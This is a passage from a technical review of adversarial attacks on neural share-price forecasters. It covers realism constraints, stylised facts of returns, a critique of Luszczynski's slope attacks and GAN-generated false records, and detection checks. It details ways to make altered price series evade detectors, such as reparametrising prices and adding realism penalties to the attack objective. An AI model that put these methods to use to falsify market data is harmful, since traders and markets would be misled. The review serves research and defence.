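| Speech, robust and imperceptible, single clips | 83% against 6% | 2.5 |
| Speech, robust and imperceptible, pairs | 89% correct | 1.7 |
| Shuffled prices, pairs with feedback | 72–74% correct | 0.8–0.9 |

The imperceptible speech clips show why a test needs both single series, to measure realism, and pairs, to measure imperceptibility. The single series should come first, because a judge who has compared pairs knows what to look for.

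Before either, the judges could do their ordinary job without any warning. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they asked cardiologists for a diagnosis. They could also have asked an open question about whether anything in the trace looked odd and what probably caused it. The answers would distinguish a judge who sees nothing from one who sees a disturbance and blames the equipment. Including some genuine series with ordinary instrument noise would help, because a judge who rejects those as often as the adversarial ones is reacting to noise and not to the attack.

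The judges should include experts and lay people. Lay people can compare shapes, but only someone who knows the source can say whether a heart or an engine could have produced a curve. A random half of each group should get feedback. Judges without feedback show what an unprepared inspector would notice, while the others show how quickly an inspector could learn to recognise an attack after the first few cases come to light.

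The test also needs enough series. With 100 independent answers, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so a judge who scores 50% might have a true accuracy of 60%. Narrowing that to 5 points takes nearly 400 answers. Many answers about the same seven heartbeats are not independent, so the test has to spread them over many series and several judges.

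## What makes an altered price series realistic

There are more ways to check whether a price series is realistic than there are for a heartbeat or an engine recording. The series must follow the exchange's rules and satisfy simple arithmetic, its daily changes must resemble those of other traded assets, and it must be consistent with other records of the same market. A short program can check much of this.

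Many of the checks use log returns. If $p_t$ is the price on day $t$, the log return is

$$r_t = \log p_t - \log p_{t-1}.$$

For small moves, the log return is close to the percentage change. A rise from 100 to 102 is a log return of 0.0198, or about 2%.

### Rules that every price record obeys

Daily share data usually contain four prices: the open, the high, the low and the close. *Autoencoder based Hybrid Multi-Task Predictor Network for Daily Open-High-Low-Close Prices Prediction* (2022) lists the rules they obey. Every price is positive, the high is above the low, and the open and close lie between them. (A share that trades at a single price all day has an equal high and low, so a checking program should allow that too.)

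An attack that treats the four prices as separate inputs can easily break these rules. Suppose a share opens at 100.00, peaks at 100.80, bottoms at 99.50 and closes at 100.60. With a budget of 0.50, FGSM could raise the close to 101.10 and lower the high to 100.30, so that the share closes above its highest price of the day.

*Forecasting open-high-low-close data contained in candlestick chart* (2021) prevents such errors in forecasts by converting the four prices into unrestricted numbers, and an attacker could do the same. Writing $O$, $H$, $L$ and $C$ for the prices, one suitable conversion is

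$$u_1 = \log L, \quad u_2 = \log(H - L), \quad u_3 = \log\frac{O - L}{H - O}, \quad u_4 = \log\frac{C - L}{H - C}.$$

Any four values of $u$ convert back into prices in the right order, so the attacker can run an ordinary gradient attack on $u$. Without a small adjustment, the conversion fails on days when the share opens or closes exactly at its high or low, which happens in real data.

A day's prices can be in the right order and still look unusual. If the attacker raises the close in the example by 2%, to 102.61, the high must rise to at least that level, which widens the day's range from 1.30 to at least 3.11.

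Exchanges also set a minimum price step, often one cent. Attacks produce prices with many decimal places, so the attacker has to round them. For a 100-dollar share, rounding to the nearest cent changes the price by at most 0.005%. For a 2-dollar share, one cent is 0.5% of the price, so a planned change of 0.16% rounds to zero.

A defender can't detect altered prices in every data set by checking whether they fall on whole cents. Suppliers rescale old prices after a share split so that the split doesn't look like a crash. After a three-for-one split, an old price of 100.00 becomes 33.333..., so genuine adjusted prices often don't fall on a whole cent.

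Forecasting models often take inputs computed from the price. Luszczynski's victim model used averages and standard deviations over the last 5, 10 and 20 days, exponential moving averages, log returns and a five-day rate of change. The attack recomputes all of them from the altered price at every step, so they stay consistent with it. If an attacker altered the five-day average separately, a defender could detect the change by averaging the last five prices.

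Recomputing the inputs from the altered prices also limits what the attack can do to each one. An alternating $\pm\varepsilon$ change in the prices shifts a 5-day average by only $\varepsilon/5$ and leaves the 10-day and 20-day averages unchanged. It mainly changes the returns and the rolling standard deviations.

### How attacks scale the budget

A fixed budget in dollars makes little sense across different shares, because one dollar is trivial for a share at 500 dollars and enormous for one at 2. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, therefore divide each change by the price on that day:

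$$\|\delta\|_x = \left( \sum_i \left( \frac{\delta_i}{x_i} \right)^2 \right)^{1/2}.$$

The norm stays the same if every price and every change doubles. The budget caps the norm over the whole series. A budget of 0.016 lets the attacker change one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each, 100 prices by 0.16% each, or all 241 daily prices in the victim model's input by about 0.1% each.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also keep every altered price positive by projecting any zero or negative price back into the allowed range. This rule has no effect on perturbations within a budget of 0.016, because they lower no price by more than 1.6%. It can matter during the search, which penalises large perturbations but does not forbid them.

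Their victim model forecasts a probability distribution. From past prices, a recurrent network computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the next price, draws a random value from that distribution and feeds it back in to forecast the day after. Repeating this many times gives many possible futures. A trader then uses some statistic $\chi$ of them, such as the average return over ten days. The attack looks for a perturbation that minimises

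$$\|\delta\|_x + c \cdot \phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)],\, t\big),$$

where $y$ is the forecast series, $t$ is the value the attacker wants and $\phi$ measures the distance from it. Dang-Nhu and colleagues try several values of $c$ and choose one that keeps the perturbation within the budget.

The random draws make the gradient hard to compute. Dang-Nhu and colleagues solve this by writing each draw as

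$$y_i = \mu(h_i) + \eta_i\, \sigma(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the network's internal state and $\eta_i$ is a random number whose distribution does not depend on the input. With the $\eta_i$ held fixed, the forecast is an ordinary function of past prices, and the attacker can differentiate it. An alternative estimator that does not use this step gave noisier gradients. In a test that turned forecasts into "buy", "sell" or "uncertain", the version with fixed random numbers succeeded in 16% more cases at a budget of 0.1.

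Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attacked a strategy that buys the shares with the highest forecast returns and sells those with the lowest. On S&P 500 shares from the 1990s, a budget of 0.016 was enough to cause a financial loss. However, they set the attacker's target for each share using its true future return. A real attacker would not know that return, so the loss is closer to a worst case than to what an attacker could expect.

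Luszczynski sets the budget for the slope attacks at 2% of a share's median price, and describes this as a 2% limit on the change in the daily price. The two limits match only on days when the price equals the median. If the median is 100 dollars, the budget is 2 dollars every day, which is 3.3% of the price when the share trades at 60 and 1.4% when it trades at 140. At a price of about 60, opposite changes on two neighbouring days can shift a single day's return by almost 7 percentage points.

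The period the median covers also matters. Luszczynski attacked the first 300 days of records that run for up to ten years. Suppose a share rose from 50 to 200 over the whole record, with a median of 100. A budget of 2% of that median would be 4% of the price at the start. Limiting the change in the log price avoids both problems, because the limit is then nearly the same percentage of the price every day.

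A percentage limit still doesn't account for how much the share price normally moves. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, suggest a distance based on likelihood, $-\log\big(q(y')/q(y)\big)$, where $q$ is the forecaster's probability density. If that density is a normal distribution centred on $y$, the distance is $(y'-y)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The distance for a 2% change is then 16 times as large when the forecast standard deviation is 1% as when it is 4%. Yoon and colleagues use Euclidean distance in their proofs.

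In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues add one false observation at the end of the series, equal to the true value times $1+\rho$. For a share price, this would alter only one return in the model's input, but when the next genuine price arrives, the series will jump again in the opposite direction.

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies the budget to a whole set of price paths. Deep hedging uses a neural network to choose trades that offset a risk, such as that of an option. The budget limits an average of the distances between original and altered paths, each raised to the power $p$. As $p$ grows, the limit approaches a separate cap on every path. At $p = 2$, an attacker with 100 paths could leave 99 unchanged and move one by ten times the budget, so the overall limit does not ensure that each path is realistic.

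### Regularities in returns

*Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) lists eleven statistical regularities, which economists call stylised facts, that returns share across many markets and periods. Three of them matter most for an altered price series.

Successive returns are almost uncorrelated, so a linear rule can predict little about today's return from yesterday's. Cont makes an exception for returns over periods of about 20 minutes or less. One proposed explanation is that trades switch between dealers' buying price and their slightly higher selling price. Genuine trade-by-trade prices therefore contain a small sawtooth pattern.

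Returns also have heavy tails, meaning extreme days are far more common than under a normal distribution. Cont describes the tail as roughly a power law, with an exponent between two and five for most data sets. With an exponent of three, a move twice as large is eight times as rare. Under a normal distribution, a move of six standard deviations is more than a million times as rare as one of three.

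Finally, volatility clusters. Large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves, so the sizes of returns are positively correlated over time even though the returns themselves are not. This correlation fades slowly, roughly as $k^{-\beta}$ after $k$ periods, with $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4. At $\beta = 0.3$, about a quarter of the one-period correlation remains after 100 periods.

Not every genuine share shows all eleven regularities, so a program that required all of them would reject genuine records. In *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023; journal version 2025), Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues tested the regularities on the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index, using every reported trade over 103 days in 2018 and 2019. They found clear support for eight and none for the other three.

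Typical values also vary between assets. Luszczynski gives a kurtosis of 5.74 for the daily returns of the share with ticker A, while *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (2026) gives 15.9 for Japan's Nikkei 225 index between 2023 and early 2026. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, or 0 in papers that subtract 3. It makes more sense to compare an altered series with the same asset's history than with one value for all assets.

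### What a 2% change in prices does to returns

Even when the change to each price is limited, the returns can still look quite odd. If an attack moves every log price up or down by $\varepsilon$, the return shifts by $2\varepsilon$ wherever the direction of the move changes from one price to the next, as in FGSM's sawtooth.

The following figures are a calculation for an invented attack, not a published result. The original daily returns have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.63% and a kurtosis of 5.74, as for the share with ticker A, and successive returns are uncorrelated. The attack moves each log price by 0.02, and its signs are unrelated to the returns. If the sign changes from one day to the next with probability $q$, independently each time, the new variance and lag-one correlation are

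$$\sigma'^2 = \sigma^2 + 4\varepsilon^2 q, \qquad \rho'_1 = -\frac{4\varepsilon^2 q^2}{\sigma^2 + 4\varepsilon^2 q}.$$

| | Original | Sign changes every day ($q=1$) | Random signs ($q=0.5$) | Sign changes one day in ten ($q=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | 1.63% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Lag-one correlation | 0 | −0.86 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| Kurtosis | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
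| Remaining autocorrelation of squared returns | 100% | 16% | 18% | 46% |

The alternating attack breaks all three regularities. Successive returns become strongly negatively correlated because almost every rise is followed by a fall. The heavy tails disappear because nearly every day now has a move of around 4%, so extreme days no longer stand out. Most of the clustering disappears for the same reason.

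A defender could detect this negative lag-one correlation even in a short record. With 99 genuine returns, chance alone gives a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction. A value of −0.38 is nearly four times that size, and −0.86 is more than eight times. Heavy tails are harder to check, since the most extreme 5% of 99 returns is only five values.

If the sign of the perturbation changes one day in ten, the altered series would easily pass the correlation test. Each price still moves by 2%, but most neighbouring prices move in the same direction. How often the sign changes in a gradient attack depends on the model being attacked, and an iterative attack may move some prices by less than the full 2%.

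Whether the altered prices look realistic also depends on the size of the budget. Dang-Nhu and colleagues' budget of 0.016, spread evenly over 241 prices, moves each by about 0.1%. Even if the changes alternated between up and down every day, the standard deviation of returns would rise only from 1.63% to 1.64% and the lag-one correlation would be about −0.02, so the returns would look ordinary on these measures.

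Whether a sawtooth looks genuine also depends on the time scale. For a 100-dollar share with a one-cent gap between buying and selling prices, trade-by-trade prices jump about 0.005% above and below the midpoint. A 2% zigzag in daily closes is 400 times as large, and the gap can't explain it.

### Agreement with outside records

A series with realistic returns can still conflict with the rest of the market. Shares tend to rise and fall together, and *Stylized facts for daily and monthly asset returns*, a textbook chapter, describes negative correlations between assets as unusual. If the share in the example had a correlation of 0.6 with a market index, the alternating attack would reduce that correlation to 0.23, and random signs would reduce it to 0.30.

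This check also applies to attacks that leave the target share alone. Liu and colleagues alter other series to mislead the forecast of one. They limit each change to avoid outlier detection and, in one version, choose the altered series at random. Neither measure preserves the way an altered share moves with the market, so a program could detect the change by comparing the share with those it usually moves with.

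Altered prices can also be compared with trading volume, which normally rises on days with large price moves. This is one of Cont's eleven regularities. If an attacker alters the prices but not the volume, the zigzag produces moves of around 4% on low-volume days as well as high-volume ones. The attacker could alter the volume to match, but would then have to keep it consistent with other records of the same trades.

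Whether a price change fits the news is harder to express as a formula. A 4% move in one share's price often has a reason, such as a profit warning or a takeover bid. An analyst who finds no reason may suspect that the series was altered, but share prices sometimes move this much without an obvious cause.

The simplest outside check is to compare a price with another supplier's record of it. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues explain that exchanges and other trading venues in the United States must report every trade to consolidated feeds, so a copy exists outside any one company's database. Off-exchange venues can take up to ten seconds to report a trade, and clock differences leave the exact order of trades uncertain. These timing differences could confuse a comparison of individual trades, but they would not explain a closing price that differs by 2%.

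For older prices, the defender should compare returns rather than price levels. Two honest suppliers may adjust differently for dividends. Between dividends, their price levels then differ by a constant factor, but their returns agree.

An altered share price is unusually hard to hide because almost anyone can look up the price of a listed share, whereas someone judging a heartbeat recording rarely has the original. Checking the price against a second source fails to expose the change only if the attacker also controls that source or has moved the market price itself by trading.

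### How researchers measure realism

Researchers who generate artificial prices, for example to test trading strategies, also need to know whether their series are realistic, but they have not agreed on a measure. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025) compares papers on generated financial series and lists about twenty metrics, from autocorrelation to the performance of a trading strategy. Only a few of the papers also check combinations of assets, such as the profits and losses of a portfolio.

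Many researchers test for a few stylised facts. *CoFinDiff* (2025) focuses on heavy tails and volatility clustering. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) also tests for a tail exponent of about three and a positive correlation between volume and the size of returns. These tests can be loose. For example, the 2026 paper accepts any kurtosis above that of a normal distribution as evidence of heavy tails. The alternating attack fails that test, but the version whose signs change one day in ten passes it.

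*Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) points out that these tests cover only established regularities. It also warns that summary statistics can lose important information about the order of events, and that there is no established quantitative measure for arbitrary aspects of realism.

*Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* compares three standard price models with the Nikkei 225 and shows why a single score can mislead. The simplest model, in which returns are independent and normally distributed, did worst on almost every measure. A model with sudden jumps came closer to the index's kurtosis, while one with changing volatility did better on a mix of measures. The ranking therefore depends on which features the researcher considers.

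Training a detector avoids having to choose features in advance. *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework* (Masi et al., 2026) trains an LSTM to distinguish real sequences from generated ones and uses the result as a realism score. It still checks stylised facts separately.

Testing a trading strategy on a price series can also reveal that the series is unrealistic. In *Beyond Visual Realism*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a strategy that buys when the price has risen over the past 60 days and sells short otherwise. On real returns of the Shanghai Composite Index from 2004 to 2024, it earned 33.1% a year. On series from two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce data that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, it appeared to earn more than 2,000% a year. Zhang and colleagues note that such series can look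 plausible on a plot.

Most of this work concerns series generated from scratch. An altered series starts from real data and inherits much of its long-term behaviour, so it may pass general tests more easily. But unlike a generated series, it also has to match one particular history.

### Writing realism into the attack

Zhang and colleagues went on to train a GAN with penalties for missing four stylised facts. The penalty for volatility clustering is

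$$\mathcal{L}_{ACF} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \rho_k(r^2) - \rho_k(\hat r^2) \Big)^2,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ days apart, $r$ is the real series and $\hat r$ the generated one. The other penalties cover heavy tails, the tendency of volatility to rise after losses, and the relationship between volatility over short and long periods. An attacker could add the same terms to an attack's objective, with the original series as $r$ and the altered one as $\hat r$.

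The attacker then has to decide how much weight to give each term. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adjusts the weights during the attack. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\delta} \max_{\lambda_j \ge 0} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,g(x+\delta) + \sum_j \lambda_j h_j(x+\delta),$$

where $g$ falls as the attack succeeds and $h_j$ is positive when the altered input breaks rule $j$. While a rule remains broken, its weight $\lambda_j$ grows, which pushes the search back towards inputs that obey it. The paper also describes a way to learn the rules from data when nobody has written them down.

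An attack can handle the various requirements on a price series in different ways:

| Requirement | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Positive prices, open and close within the day's range | Attack transformed prices that always obey the rules |
| Correct moving averages and other derived inputs | Recompute them at every step |
| Minimum price step | Round the prices, then test whether the attack still works |
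| Normal volatility, correlation and tails | Add penalties, given enough data to estimate them |
| Agreement with related assets and volume | Add penalties, given access to those series |
| Agreement with the news | Check afterwards, usually by hand |
| Agreement with another supplier's record | Nothing, unless that record changes too |

Rounding belongs at the end because very small changes don't alter a rounded price, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The penalty for heavy tails is hard to apply to short series. Zhang and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,520 daily returns, about ten years, while the input to Luszczynski's forecaster covers 100 days, and a tail estimate from so few days would be mostly noise.

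A penalty on one statistic can also shift the distortion to others. Suppose an attacker penalises only the lag-one correlation of returns. A perturbation that alternates between +0.02 for two days and −0.02 for two days leaves that correlation at zero, but the correlation between returns two days apart becomes −0.75, and the standard deviation of returns doubles to 3.3%.

Something similar may have happened to Zhang and colleagues' generator. It had the smallest error on their measure of heavy tails, at 0.0146 compared with 0.0776 for the better of the two ordinary GANs. But the losses in its trading results had hardly any tail. For real data, the loss at the edge of the worst 5% of days was 1.10%, and the average loss beyond that edge was 2.23%. For the new generator, the figures were 0.91% and 0.92%. A normal distribution with the same average and volatility would give an average loss of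 about 1.1% on those days, so the strategy's losses had a thinner tail than that.

The results for the rise in volatility after losses are hard to interpret because the reported errors are 32 to 34 for every model, while the error is defined as the difference between two correlations, which cannot exceed 2. The generator's error on this measure was also slightly larger than the standard GAN's, despite the penalty. As with detectors, the fairer test uses statistics that the attack's objective did not include.

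## A test on share prices: slope attacks and generated series

Luszczynski's study introduces two attacks that change the slope of a share-price forecast, tests them against a detector, and trains a network to generate entire false price records. It was an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto, posted as a preprint on 24 November 2025. The study used a single victim model, white-box access and no human judges.

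### Two ways to tilt a forecast

The data are daily prices for S&P 500 shares from May 2015 to May 2025. Luszczynski left out shares with fewer than 600 days of records and used 360 of the rest for training, 48 for validation and 72 for testing.

The victim model is N-HiTS, a forecasting network whose blocks read the series at different sampling rates and add up their forecasts. It predicts 20 days of prices from the previous 100. Luszczynski moves this window along the record and averages all the forecasts for the same day. On the test shares, the average error was $4.11, or 3.48% of the price. The forecasts follow the general trend but miss small fluctuations, probably because the model was trained on hundreds of different shares.

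An attacker gains little from a forecast that is merely wrong, and would rather have one that makes people buy or sell. Luszczynski's attacks therefore measure the slope of the forecast $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and push it in a chosen direction. The General Slope Attack uses only the endpoints, and the Least-Squares Slope Attack uses the line of best fit:

$$m_{\text{end}} = \frac{y_N - y_1}{N-1}, \qquad m_{\text{fit}} = \frac{\sum_i (i - \bar i)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (i - \bar i)^2}.$$

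Both attacks minimise the same loss, where $u$ is $1$ for an upward tilt, $-1$ for a downward one and $0$ for a flat forecast:

$$L(m) = \begin{cases} c\,e^{-u d m} & \text{if } u = \pm 1, \\ c\,m^2 & \text{if } u = 0. \end{cases}$$

The constants $c$ and $d$ set how steeply the loss rises when the slope goes the wrong way, but they probably make no difference here. Like BIM, the attack changes prices in small steps that use only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign. If the attack computes one slope per share, as the published algorithm indicates, the exponential loss gives the same steps as maximising or minimising $m$.

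The attack alters one continuous price record, and every forecasting window comes from that record, so it avoids the conflicts between windows that *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* criticises.

### Results with a 2% budget

Luszczynski attacked the first 300 days of each test record, with a budget of 2% of the share's median price. The first 100 days are needed as input, which leaves 200 days of forecasts. The table gives averages over the test shares, with errors in dollars and slopes in dollars per day:

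| Attack | Mean error | Endpoint slope | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| FGSM | 2.57 | 0.0322 | 0.0234 |
| BIM | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| Stealthy Iterative Method | 2.57 | 0.0337 | 0.0223 |
| Endpoint attack, up | 2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| Endpoint attack, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.0175 |
| Endpoint attack, flat | 2.30 | 0.0180 | 0.0200 |
| Fitted-line attack, up | 2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |
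| Fitted-line attack, down | 2.71 | 0.0156 | −0.0050 |

The upward endpoint attack doubled the endpoint slope but raised the mean error by only 5%. BIM raised the error by 57% and the slope by 3%. A company that monitors only the mean error of its forecasts would therefore notice BIM much sooner than the endpoint attack. With a smaller budget of 0.5%, the endpoint attack still raised the endpoint slope by 30%, and the fitted-line attack raised the slope of the fitted line by 34%.

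With the doubled slope, the forecast rises by about 13.50 dollars over 200 days instead of 6.70. But a user of N-HiTS sees only 20 days at a time. The 200 values come from separate forecasts, the first made on day 100 and the last on day 280, and the table doesn't show how far the attack tilted any one of them. Because the slopes are in dollars, expensive shares also have more weight in the average.

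Luszczynski chose the first 300 days because the error there was low, at $2.15 compared with $4.11 over the full records. As a percentage of the price, the error was slightly higher, at 3.82% compared with 3.48%, so the forecasts were no better in that period. The dollar error was probably lower because the shares were cheaper.

The flat version of the endpoint attack seems to have failed, since it left an average slope of 0.0180 while the downward version reached almost zero. Luszczynski suggests that its quadratic penalty was too weak, but the strength of the penalty should not matter with sign steps. A simpler explanation is that positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. Suppose three forecasts have slopes of 0.12, 0.06 and −0.06, and an attack can move each by 0.03. The downward attack lowers all three, so the average falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The flat attack lowers the first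 two and raises the third, which brings every slope closer to zero but lowers the average only to 0.03. The average absolute slope would be a better score for the flat attack.

Shen and Li's Stealthy Iterative Method uses cosine similarity. As Luszczynski describes it, the method makes a copy of the original prices raised by the whole budget, and switches to that copy if it is more similar to the original than the altered prices are. The copy's cosine similarity to the original is extremely close to 1, so a sawtooth change of the same size would nearly always be less similar. The method may therefore often do little more than raise every price by the same amount, which would explain why the forecast error rose while both slopes stayed almost exactly the same.

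### Other attacks that steer a forecast

Luszczynski argues that earlier targeted attacks were impractical because the attacker either had to create a new target series for every input or could only shift the forecast up or down. This fairly describes some of them. Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, attacked forecasts of Google's share price with the target $y + \alpha|y|$, where $\alpha$ is 1 or −1, which doubles a positive value or reduces it to zero. They also tried capping the forecast at a threshold and changing only a chosen stretch of it.

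*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the target $y + 0.1|y|$, where $y$ is the true future series, which a real attacker would not know. Because the target is so close to the truth, moving a forecast towards it could make the forecast more accurate.

Other researchers had already avoided hand-drawn targets. In one experiment, Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked the predicted return over $h$ days, $y_h / x_{\text{last}} - 1$, where $x_{\text{last}}$ is the last known price. Their rule gave a "buy" signal if the return's whole 95% confidence interval lay above a threshold, and a "sell" signal if it lay below. The attack aimed slightly past the threshold to push the interval across it. Luszczynski's two slopes are also statistics of the forecast, so the same method could target them. Unlike Dang-Nhu's attack, the upward and downward slope attacks have no set target and push as far as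 the budget allows.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, computed targets from the victim model's own forecast $\hat x$:

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat x_\tau + c(\tau).$$

With $a = 1$ and $c(\tau) = b\tau$, the target is the original forecast plus a steady drift of $b$ per step. This target tilts the forecast much as the fitted-line attack does, and a program can compute it for any input. The experiments covered six forecasting models pretrained on data from many fields. Targets that changed the whole forecast were easier to reach than targets that changed a few steps. The forecasts were most sensitive to the latest input values, so an attacker who can alter only a little of a price record would probably do best to alter values near its end.

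Attacks on forecasters don't always need white-box access. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted black-box attack on forecasters built from language models. *TSFAdv* (2026) describes a black-box attack that needs at most 200 queries, and scores the attack partly by how far it changes the direction of the forecast. Luszczynski relies on white-box access, and argues that an attacker who had tampered with the forecasting software could obtain it.

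Some of these researchers claim that their attacks are hard to detect, but their evidence is weak. Govindarajulu and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of forecast errors with and without an attack. For Google, the gap was 0.68 for the upward attack and 0.96 for an untargeted one. This gap describes the forecasts, not the altered inputs, in which they found high-frequency traces that simple checks could detect. Feng and colleagues judged stealth from a plot of one series, in which their attack left fewer "burrs" than the Carlini-Wagner attack.

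### What the detector missed

Luszczynski also trained a four-layer convolutional network to detect the attacks. It was 52.08% accurate on the endpoint attack and 56.25% accurate on the fitted-line attack. Its specificity, the share of one class that it classified correctly, was 27.78% and 26.40%, respectively.

The reported scores fit a test on 72 genuine and 72 altered series, one of each for every test share. They then correspond to these counts:

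| Attack | Correct overall | Correct in the "specificity" class | Correct in the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 75 of 144 | 20 of 72 | 55 of 72 |
| Fitted-line | 81 of 144 | 19 of 72 | 62 of 72 |

The text leaves unclear whether the low specificity refers to the genuine or the altered series. In most work on detectors, specificity is the share of genuine inputs that pass. On that reading, the detector flagged 55 of the 72 series altered by the endpoint attack, but also 52 of the 72 genuine ones, so it stopped most of the attacks by rejecting most of its inputs. If specificity instead refers to the altered series, the detector flagged only 20 of them, along with 17 genuine ones, and most of the attacks got through. The abstract presents the low specificity as a success for the attacks, which fits the second reading better.

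On either reading, the detector was heavily biased towards one answer and could barely distinguish the two classes. Its sensitivity $d'$ was about 0.13 for the endpoint attack and 0.45 for the fitted-line attack. The second value is close to the 0.4 found for clinicians who compared smooth altered heartbeats with the originals.

The test was also small. Someone guessing would get 81 or more of 144 answers right about 8% of the time, so even the better result could be luck. Equally, the detector's true accuracy on the fitted-line attack could be above 60%.

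Luszczynski concludes that the slope attacks can bypass standard protection. They got past this detector, but the paper reports no detector results for FGSM, BIM or any other attack in the comparison. If this detector were also about 55% accurate on BIM, the slope attacks would be no stealthier than BIM. This is quite possible, since Pialla and colleagues' small convolutional detector was only 62% accurate on BIM.

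The slope attacks' design also does nothing to make the altered prices smoother. They use the same sign steps and kind of clipping as BIM, and differ only in what they do to the forecast. Luszczynski argues that the endpoint attack is stealthier because it leaves the middle of the forecast largely unchanged, but that is little evidence about the prices a detector examines. A fair comparison would train the same detector on each attack at the same budget. It could also include a simpler detector based on the correlation between successive returns, which a sawtooth in prices disturbs.

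### Realistic returns in an unrealistic order

Luszczynski also trained a GAN to produce false price records. The generator takes 99 consecutive daily log returns of the share with ticker A and random noise, and produces 99 new returns that should stay close to the real ones. Combined with a starting price, the new returns give the 100 prices N-HiTS needs. A second network, the critic, scores how genuine the returns look. The generator's training combines that score with the fitted-line loss, so it learns to make N-HiTS predict a rise.

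Luszczynski increased the weight on the fitted-line loss from 0.25 to 0.35 over five rounds of training. Raising it too far made the series unrealistic.

On 2,000 samples, the fitted slope of the forecast rose from −0.002 to 0.217 dollars per day, or about 4 dollars over 20 days. The generated returns had nearly the same spread as the real ones:

| Daily log returns | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
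| Mean | 0.057% | −0.099% |
| Standard deviation | 1.63% | 1.48% |
| Interquartile range | 1.82% | 1.72% |
| Skewness | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Kurtosis | 5.74 | 4.31 |

Luszczynski also computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions are identical. It was 0.00012, which Luszczynski takes as evidence that the generated data are faithful to the real data. Luszczynski gives no value for two separate sets of real samples for comparison, so it is hard to tell how small 0.00012 is.

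The mean is the exception. The gap of 0.156 percentage points is only about a tenth of the daily standard deviation, too small to show clearly in a histogram. But log returns add up. Over 99 days, the real mean gives

$$e^{99 \times 0.000571} - 1 \approx 5.8\%,$$

while the generated mean gives

$$e^{99 \times (-0.000985)} - 1 \approx -9.3\%.$$

The typical return has changed from a gain of about 6% to a loss of about 9%. A loss of that size would not look strange in a single record, because at this volatility a 99-day return commonly varies by about 16% in either direction. But across 2,000 records, the difference in the average is far too large to be chance.

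The same type of detector that did poorly on the slope attacks was 92.83% accurate on the generated series. The generator had collapsed into repeating one pattern, in which the price first rises sharply and then drops steeply. This pattern worked, apparently because N-HiTS forecasts a recovery after such a drop, which makes its forecast slope upwards.

A histogram cannot show this, because it does not record the order of the returns. If someone reordered 99 real returns with the volatility in the table so that all the gains came before all the losses, every statistic in the table would stay the same, but a share that started at 100 dollars would climb to nearly 190 and then fall to about 106. The players in Hasanhodzic and colleagues' game also had only the order of the returns to judge by.

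A realistic generated series needs believable returns in a believable order, and a collection of them also needs variety. An attacker who needs only one false record might not be caught by the repetition across generated series, at least until a defender has seen a few others. The drift in the mean would still be a problem, because a typical generated record ends about 14% below the real one it started from, and anyone can look up the real price of a listed share.

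## How believability changes the real-world risk

A false price record does little harm to anyone who compares it with the published price, however convincing its returns are. More generally, an altered series is dangerous only if the attacker can get at the data, the alteration changes what the victim model does, the altered data survive any checks, and the model's mistake benefits the attacker. These steps form a chain:

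$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{effect}) \times P(\text{survival}) \times P(\text{payoff}).$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Believability mainly affects survival. It also has a price, because attacks that hide better usually mislead the model less often. Suppose a crude attack misleads the model 90% of the time and a smooth one 60% of the time. The other figures in this table are also invented:

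| Check on the data | Crude attack survives | Smooth attack survives | Crude: effect × survival | Smooth: effect × survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Program that looks for jagged series | 10% | 80% | 9% | 48% |
| Comparison with an untouched copy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If nobody checks the data, a crude attack works better for the attacker than a believable one. If the defender can compare the data with an untouched copy, neither works. Believability therefore helps the attacker only when somebody examines the series without a reliable copy. How likely that is depends on how the attacker changes the data.

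### Altering stored or transmitted data

An attacker who gets into a database or a data feed can change the numbers directly, and often no person sees them before they reach the model. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) studied this risk for trading bots, which buy and sell shares without human approval. In their scenario, the attacker intercepts the prices that a broker sends to a bot, breaks into the broker's systems, or is the broker.

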